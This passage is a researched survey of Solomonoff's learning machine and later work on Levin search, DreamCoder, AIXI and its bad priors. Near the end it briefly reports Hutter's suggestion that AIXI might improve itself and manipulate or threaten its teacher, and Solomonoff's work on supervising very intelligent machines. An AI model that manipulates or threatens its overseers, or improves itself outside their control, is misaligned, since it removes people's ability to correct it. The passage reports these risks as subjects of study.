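Solomonoff's machine could have a similar safeguard if it averaged each function's updated probability with its original one. Learning could then at most double the bound on the search time, as in a merger of two machines. Schmidhuber's objection is a good reason to add this safeguard, which the 2010 design lacks, but not to abandon updating. Schmidhuber also expected useful code to become harder to find as the store of programs grew.

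Neither approach protects against a bad training sequence. Schmidhuber warned that badly chosen intermediate tasks can take more time than solving the final task directly, and OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself. Even in his own experiment, the solutions to the first five number tasks did not help find the general program on the sixth.

Solomonoff's description of OOPS as using Laplace's rule, with no dependence on context, is misleading. The starting probabilities in the experiments did ignore context, but OOPS did not adjust them by counting how often past solutions had used each instruction. More importantly, a running program can change the probabilities of its own remaining instructions by any computable rule, as the Hanoi solver did. These changes are temporary, so each new program has to make them again. Solomonoff wanted this flexibility in the choice of rule eventually,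 but according to *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he thought simpler probability models would do for the initial learning.

### Phase 1 on real computers

Eray Özkural of Bilkent University in Ankara set out to build Solomonoff's Phase 1 itself. He and Aykanat presented the first version, Gigamachine, in *Stochastic Grammar Based Incremental Machine Learning Using Scheme* at AGI-10, the conference where Hutter read Solomonoff's paper. Gigamachine writes programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, by choosing among the rules of the language's grammar according to stored probabilities. After each solution, it raises the probabilities of the rules that the solution used and adds the solution to the grammar as a new function.

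*Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017), a fuller account, gives the number of programs tried for each problem. Squaring a number took 25,806 trials. Raising a number to the fourth power took 25,056, because Gigamachine reused its squaring function and applied it twice. The logical function NAND took 8.4 million trials, and NOR, which came next, took about 428,000.

Gigamachine failed to learn the factorial function. It found a program that fitted the first four input/output pairs, but Özkural stopped the run after more than a day on the fifth. Solomonoff would probably have blamed the training sequence, since none of the earlier problems had required recursion. The search was also harder because Gigamachine had to choose among most of Scheme's standard library.

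Özkural also tried something close to Solomonoff's idea of using Prediction by Partial Matching (PPM). He compressed the past solutions with a general-purpose compressor from the PAQ family, added further bits to the compressed data, and decompressed the result to get new programs. Most of them had invalid Scheme syntax. A compressor can predict most characters correctly and still misplace a bracket, which is enough to make a program invalid.

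This counts against using an ordinary text compressor, but not against PPM in general. Solomonoff's machine would need a version of PPM that predicts grammar choices instead of characters. Özkural thought such a version was possible but expected his own updates to be more powerful. His result is one more reason to doubt Solomonoff's estimate of the time saved, which came from compressing Lisp code as plain text.

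Özkural (2011), in *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, added two more updates. One turns solutions into templates by leaving some of their details open, and the other collects fragments that occur more than once. He ran the same six problems on 144 processor cores, with updating switched off and then on:

| Problem | Seconds without updating | Seconds with updating |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 16 | 15 |
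| Addition | 20 | 8 |
| Test for zero | 8 | 3 |
| Fourth power | 1,760 | 6 |
| NAND | 3,497 | 210 |
| XOR | 1,849 | 4 |
| All six | 7,150 | 245 |

The comparison isolates the effect of updating, which produced a large, 29-fold gain. Nearly all of it came from the last three problems. On a shorter sequence of three problems, in which the machine had to invert simple mathematical functions, the gain was less than twofold. Neither sequence included factorial.

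Solomonoff's main criterion for a good training sequence was how well the machine did on problems outside it, and neither of Özkural's papers reports such a test. Each problem was new to the machine when it arrived, so the time the machine took to solve XOR is evidence that earlier solutions helped. But Özkural chose the problems and their order, and a machine that stores a squaring function is bound to benefit when the fourth power comes up soon after.

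### Learning a library of functions

In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) tested their system on problems it had not trained on. They trace the idea of learning as a search for programs to Solomonoff's 1964 article, and cite his 1989 paper and OOPS among the roots of program induction as an approach to general AI.

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, trying the most probable first.
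2. It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms to expose parts they have in common. It then adds to its library the parts that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions.
3. It trains a neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which functions the solution will use. Half of the training material comes from problems that DreamCoder makes up by running random programs built from its own library.

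The network connects problems to solutions, which the simplest version of Solomonoff's design does not do. The number of functions to choose from at each step grows with the library, and the network also narrows that choice.

Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 text-editing tasks and tested it on 108 others from a 2017 programming competition. It solved 3.7 percent of the test problems before training and 79.6 percent afterwards, with ten minutes allowed for each. When given the larger amount of computing that the competition allowed, it solved 84.3 percent, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4. DreamCoder also learned to sort lists with a program of five function calls, which it found in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the language DreamCoder started with, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more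 than 10^72 years.

DreamCoder also solved more test problems than versions of itself without the library or the network, and more than versions that stored whole solutions without compressing them. These comparisons are better evidence for Solomonoff's kind of update than anything from OOPS or Gigamachine. They give less support to his emphasis on training sequences, because DreamCoder worked on random samples of tasks that no teacher had put in order. However, people chose the tasks and included some easy enough to start with.

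DreamCoder learned one domain at a time. Given only recursion and a few basic instructions from the Lisp of 1959, it needed about a year of processor time, spread over 64 processors, to work out the standard functions for handling lists. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so few starting instructions was unlikely to be the best route to AI.

### Searching for moves

Another line of work applies Levin search to sequences of moves in a puzzle. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search and tested it on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A policy assigns a probability to each move. The search extends the sequences with the lowest d/π first, where d is a sequence's length and π is its probability. If the search used 1/π instead, it could follow an endless branch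 whose probability stays at 1/2 and never reach a solution of probability 1/4.

Levin tree search examines at most d/π sequences before reaching a solution of length d and probability π. Orseau and colleagues adapted this bound from a theorem they credit to Solomonoff. If c is the solution's ratio d/π, every sequence examined by then has a length of at most c times its probability. The longest sequences on the different branches have probabilities that add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most c, which limits the number of sequences examined to c. The search doesn't repeat rounds, so it avoids the extra factor of four in ordinary Levin search.

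A later version, *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023), took its policy from context models, the family of compression methods that includes PPM. For Rubik's cube, each context is the state of two of the small pieces, and the policy multiplies the predictions of all the contexts that apply. Training reduces the sum of d/π over the solved puzzles, which is very close to the sum of Solomonoff's conceptual jump sizes (CJS).

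The model that best compresses past solutions does not always give the fastest search. Suppose one model gives the solutions to two problems probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000, and another gives both 1/100. The two models compress the solutions equally well, because the product of the probabilities is 1/10,000 in both cases. But if each test takes one step, the two searches take a total of about 1,010 steps with the first model and 200 with the second.

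On separate test puzzles, the context models solved every 24-tile sliding puzzle, in about a quarter of a second on average, while a neural network trained on the same 50,000 puzzles solved fewer than 1 percent. For Rubik's cube, the search examined about 500 positions on average, compared with roughly 600,000 for an earlier system, DeepCubeA. But DeepCubeA was looking for short solutions, and its solutions averaged 21.5 moves, compared with 81.7 for the context models. These results support Solomonoff's hope that fast, context-based prediction could guide a Levin search, although researchers designed the contexts for each puzzle and each policy learned only one puzzle.

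*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, by Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), addresses the problem of jumps that are too large. Their method in effect starts a new Levin search from every position it reaches and divides the time among these searches. If a useful intermediate position gets a large enough share, the search time depends mainly on the hardest stage of the route rather than on the probability of the whole route. A trainer can shorten a search in the same way by breaking a problem into steps, but here the program looks for the steps itself. It favours positions in newly reached regions of the puzzle, positions that a learned estimate places close to the goal, or both. On the puzzles tested, it learned more efficiently than earlier methods of this type.

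### Language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, so it can also guide a search. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) has language models propose steps of reasoning and uses Levin tree search to decide which line of reasoning to extend. This avoids the extra queries that other methods use to rate each step. In tests with four models on block-stacking, logic and sorting problems, the method was at least as accurate as the usual search methods with the same number of queries.

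This method clearly descends from Levin search, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits the time needed to complete some answer the model proposed, and that answer may be wrong. The method also leaves out Solomonoff's update, so solving one problem does not change the model's probabilities for the next.

General-purpose language models used on their own only resemble Solomonoff's machine, but they now learn very well from a few input/output pairs. Each problem in the ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the output for a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in "ARC-AGI-2" (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored only 3 percent. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The problems are similar in form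 to those Solomonoff planned to give his machine, and to the grids of symbols in his 1956 manuscript.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict an enormous amount of text, which adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network. Those weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, whereas Solomonoff's machine was to learn from a trainer's problems and change its probabilities after every solution. A language model also does not ordinarily test candidate functions in order of probability and running time, so the bound on search time does not apply to it.

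## How the proposal compares with AIXI and later universal agents

Solomonoff's machine answers the problems a trainer gives it. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter extended algorithmic probability (ALP) to choosing actions. His AIXI is the standard example of a universal agent, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and acts to collect the most reward. Unlike Solomonoff's machine, AIXI has no list of problems to work through, and its actions can affect everything that happens to it later.

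### AIXI's action rule

AIXI's life is a series of numbered cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number. The last cycle is m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives this rule for choosing the action:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : M(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^−ℓ(q)

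The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The reference machine M runs q with the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The last sum works like ALP, except that the programs also receive the actions. The square brackets add up the rewards from now until the end. Each remaining Σ averages over the observations and rewards the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. The two alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Argmax selects the action with the highest total.

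Suppose an agent has two levers, and only two programs fit its history so far. Under the 10-bit program, the left lever always gives a reward of 5 and the right lever gives nothing. Under the 12-bit program, the left lever gives 5 and the right lever gives 20. The programs have weights of 2^−10 and 2^−12, so the first has a probability of 80 percent and the second 20 percent.

With one cycle to go, the left lever is worth 5 and the right lever is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so AIXI pulls left. With two cycles to go, pulling left twice earns 10. Pulling right first reveals which program is correct, so the agent can then choose the better lever. This earns 0.8 × (0 + 5) + 0.2 × (20 + 20) = 12 on average, so AIXI pulls right. It explores here without a separate instruction to do so, because its calculation of expected reward includes what the agent could earn by using the information.

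### Answering problems and choosing actions

Schmidhuber uses an example with two boxes to show how a search for solutions differs from this kind of planning. In trial n the left box holds 100n Swiss francs and the right box holds 2^n. The agent knows neither rule and may open one box per trial. The left box holds more through trial 9 (900 francs against 512), so a search for the policy that would have earned the most so far settles on opening the left box. In trial 10 the right box holds 1,024 francs and the left box 1,000. A good reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards, works out how the amounts grow and switches to the right box in time for trial 10.

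Given pairs such as "3, right" and 8, Solomonoff's machine could look for a function that produces the amounts and use it to predict 1,024 for trial 10. But someone has to supply the pairs. An agent on its own learns about the right box by opening it, and doing so in the first three trials costs 98, 196 and 292 francs, or 586 altogether. The agent never recovers that money if the game ends after trial 9, but if the game runs to trial 11, switching to the right box at trial 10 earns an extra 972 francs. AIXI compares such losses and gains because its rule plans to the last cycle, while nothing in the 2010 design makes this comparison.

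Solomonoff's machine can do without it as long as its mistakes have no lasting effects. The number of candidates that fail in a Levin search for one problem doesn't affect which problem the trainer sets next. Outside a computer, failures can have lasting effects. Schmidhuber acknowledged that his OOPS loses its theoretical guarantee when it cannot reset the environment, as with a real robot arm.

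A machine that only predicts can still change the world if people hear its predictions. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave the example of two public forecasts, one that many people will be hurt and another that nobody will be. Publishing either one might make it come true. The predictor can't choose between them on accuracy, so he suggested giving it "ethical guidelines" or letting a person choose which to publish. This is a choice between actions, which the 2010 machine has no way to make.

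### Routes to something computable

AIXI is incomputable for the same reason as ALP. Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, considers only agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overstates the reward it will get. In each cycle it runs all the accepted programs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest reward estimate. But there are about 2^l candidates, so with a limit of 100 bits a cycle could take about 10^30 times as long as running one program. Hutter calls the result intractable.

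Hutter's fastest-algorithm search of 2002 aims to reduce the huge constant factor in Levin search. It looks for proofs that a program solves a formally specified problem within a stated time, and it spends most of its computing time on the program with the best proven time limit. This reduces the slowdown factor to less than 5, and Hutter later brought it arbitrarily close to 1. But the method also adds a constant amount of computing time that is exponential in the length of the proof.

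If the best program takes one second and the constant in Levin search is 2^50, the search could take 36 million years. For the same problem, Hutter's method would need less than five seconds plus the fixed overhead, but even a very short proof of 500 bits would make that overhead at least 2^500 steps. Schmidhuber remarks that constants larger than this make no sense within our universe. He also points out that neither method learns from earlier problems, whereas Solomonoff relied on such learning to shrink the constant. A proof also doesn't help with the task Solomonoff starts from, because a few input/output pairs don't formally specify the function the trainer has in mind.

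Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, uses proofs to decide how to improve itself. It starts with a description of its hardware, software and goal, and searches for a proof that some change to its own code would serve the goal better than continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the change, which may alter the proof search itself. Solomonoff's Phase 2 would have accepted a new way of updating if it compressed past solutions better. This is much easier to check, but it is weaker evidence of how the method will do on future problems. The Gödel machine's standard is so strict that the machine may never change its code, because proofs are rarely available for useful changes.

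In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests. Their program uses a fixed language model to rewrite the code of a programming assistant, tests each new version on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 percent. This resembles Phase 2, but the program changes the tools around the language model, not the model's own probabilities.

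*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness and colleagues, 2011) describes the first approximation of AIXI to learn several games, which used a much narrower class of environments. The agent predicts each bit of the next observation and reward from the most recent actions, observations and rewards, as Prediction by Partial Matching (PPM) does. The agent averages over all context trees up to a fixed depth, giving simpler trees more weight. Each tree is a different way of deciding how far back to look. Context-tree weighting, a compression method, calculates this average quickly despite the enormous number of trees. To plan, the agent samples possible futures from its model and samples more of those that follow promising actions.

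Without being given the rules, the same program learned noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker game), several small mazes and a version of Pacman in which the player sees only part of the board. It came close to optimal play in most of the games, but not in Pacman, where it learned to find food and avoid ghosts but failed to chase the ghosts when it could have eaten them. Learning took thousands to millions of cycles. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues, including Veness, reported that one learning method had reached roughly human level on more than half of 49 Atari games. Their method trained a deep neural network separately on each game and did not approximate ALP.

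Giving up completeness made the context-tree agent practical. It can't learn a pattern that depends on anything further back than the depth of its trees, so it would predict the digits of π no better than chance. PPM has the same weakness, but Solomonoff planned to use it only as a starting point.

### When the choice of reference machine does lasting harm

Solomonoff compared the choice of reference machine to what a human infant is born with, such as an expectation of breathing air and an immune system ready for certain kinds of challenge. The comparison is a fair defence for a predictor, because data eventually correct a poor choice. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this correction is not guaranteed for AIXI.

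For any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing useful, they construct a universal reference machine that makes AIXI behave that way as long as it can expect more than some tiny amount of reward. On this machine, the shortest programs describe worlds that look normal until the agent departs from the chosen behaviour, and then give no more reward. AIXI considers these worlds so probable that it doesn't risk departing from that behaviour.

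A small change to the lever example has the same effect. Suppose the 10-bit program also stops all payments permanently once the agent pulls the right lever. With h cycles left, the left lever earns 5h and the right lever earns 0.2 × 20h = 4h on average, so AIXI pulls left however many cycles remain. If the 12-bit program is the true one, the agent collects a quarter of what it could have. It never gets evidence of this, because both programs predict the 5 it receives each cycle.

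AIXI predicts 5 and receives 5 in this example, so its predictions are perfect. The convergence theorem for ALP holds but doesn't help, because it covers only predictions of the data that arrives, and a choice between actions also depends on beliefs about what the other actions would have led to. A predictor that watched someone else pull the right lever would drop the false program after one failed prediction. AIXI would have to pull the lever itself to get that evidence, and under its prior, doing so would be ruinous.

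The same paper undermines one of Hutter's arguments for AIXI. In 2012 he called AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property when the class of environments includes all computable ones. For any policy, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else, so even an agent that always takes the same action is optimal in this sense.

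One remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues studied an agent that picks a program at random according to the current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In the lever example, it picks the 12-bit program one time in five, pulls the right lever and finds the 20. In the long run, its expected reward approaches the best available from its current situation. But if the trap is real, the agent enters it, and every action is then equally good because none gives any reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later argued that any agent with such a guarantee in every computable environment will eventually try something that destroys or disables it, if such a thing exists.

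Another remedy would be a neutral reference machine. Markus Müller tried to define one in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) by giving more weight to machines that others can easily simulate, but he proved that this method doesn't produce any weighting.

Hutter expected AIXI to need a teacher and suitable training sequences in its "childhood", which brings his agent closer to Solomonoff's. A teacher who made the agent pull the right lever once would refute the 10-bit program, but a slightly longer program could still put the trap on the second pull. The teacher therefore needs to know which dangers are real and how to show that the others are not. Solomonoff wanted to put this kind of knowledge into the reference machine from the start.

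His favourable view of that choice is fairly well justified for the machine he designed. Bad initial probabilities make its searches longer, perhaps by centuries, but they don't stop the trainer from presenting the next problem or showing the right answer. The risk is greater in Phase 2, when the machine revises its own way of updating, because each revision affects every later search, including the search for a better revision. A bad revision could make its own replacement very hard to find, unless the machine keeps some weight on its original probabilities.

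### Agents that are part of the world

AIXI's rule also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) tries to relax this assumption. It describes agents that start from an ALP-like prior and predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can take into account that other agents run similar programs and are predicting it, which allows kinds of cooperation that ordinary AIXI agents cannot reach.

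In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) return to the programs that print x and then nothing more, which Solomonoff removed by normalizing. One can interpret these programs' share of the probability as an agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that complete ignorance of what comes next is an equally natural interpretation, and they work out how an agent would then value its options. Neither paper offers a practical program or removes the dependence on the reference machine.

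### Self-improvement, supervision and timing

Solomonoff wanted Phase 2 to improve Phase 1, but in the 2010 paper he did not discuss what goals such a machine would have or how people would control it. Hutter raised these questions about AIXI. In 2012 he thought AIXI would probably improve itself, since that would bring more reward, and he suggested investigating whether it might manipulate or threaten its teacher.

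The omission is odd, because Solomonoff had thought about the dangers for most of his life. Grace Solomonoff writes that as a student in Chicago he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, and that nobody responded. In a 1967 research report he discussed how to supervise very intelligent machines. According to its abstract, he compared the problem to dealing with ambitious subordinates and proposed a remedy for the case of machines.

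By 1985 he was more worried about the speed of change. He modelled a research community of size c, made up of people and machines, that spends money at a constant rate R on computers to enlarge itself. If x is the computing power that a dollar buys, then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The second equation makes the rate of improvement proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A so that x doubles every four years when c is 1, its starting value. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite time, which he called the "infinity point". If R is enough to buy a tenth of the original community per year at starting prices, c reaches that point in about 11 years. He expected at least hundredfold growth in that time, though not literally infinite growth.

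Almost all of that growth comes from the feedback in the second equation. If x kept doubling every four years, c would be only about 4.3 after 11 years. The forecast therefore depends on whether a community twice as large makes progress twice as fast, even after it has made the easier discoveries. Solomonoff offered little evidence for this beyond the record of new computing technologies. On the consequences, he wrote that if people could not understand a new technology, they "would be foolish indeed to use it in any way".

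In the abstract of his lecture "Machine Learning: Past and Future", Solomonoff later wrote that he "would be much surprised if it took as much as 20 years" to reach the singularity. His website dates the abstract to 2003, but the bibliography *Ray Solomonoff* says he gave the lecture at Dartmouth's AI@50 conference on 13–15 July 2006. Counting from the lecture, the twenty years ended in July 2026 without the "real discontinuity" he had described.

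Solomonoff also named an earlier sign, writing that the move toward the singularity would begin when AI played a significant part in shortening the time that computing costs take to halve. Something similar now seems to be happening in AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude language models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

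The estimate is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also measures the progress of models rather than the cost of computing. Still, Solomonoff's 1985 model predicts such a doubling of the pace once machines contribute as much research as people do, though it assumes the pace will then keep rising.
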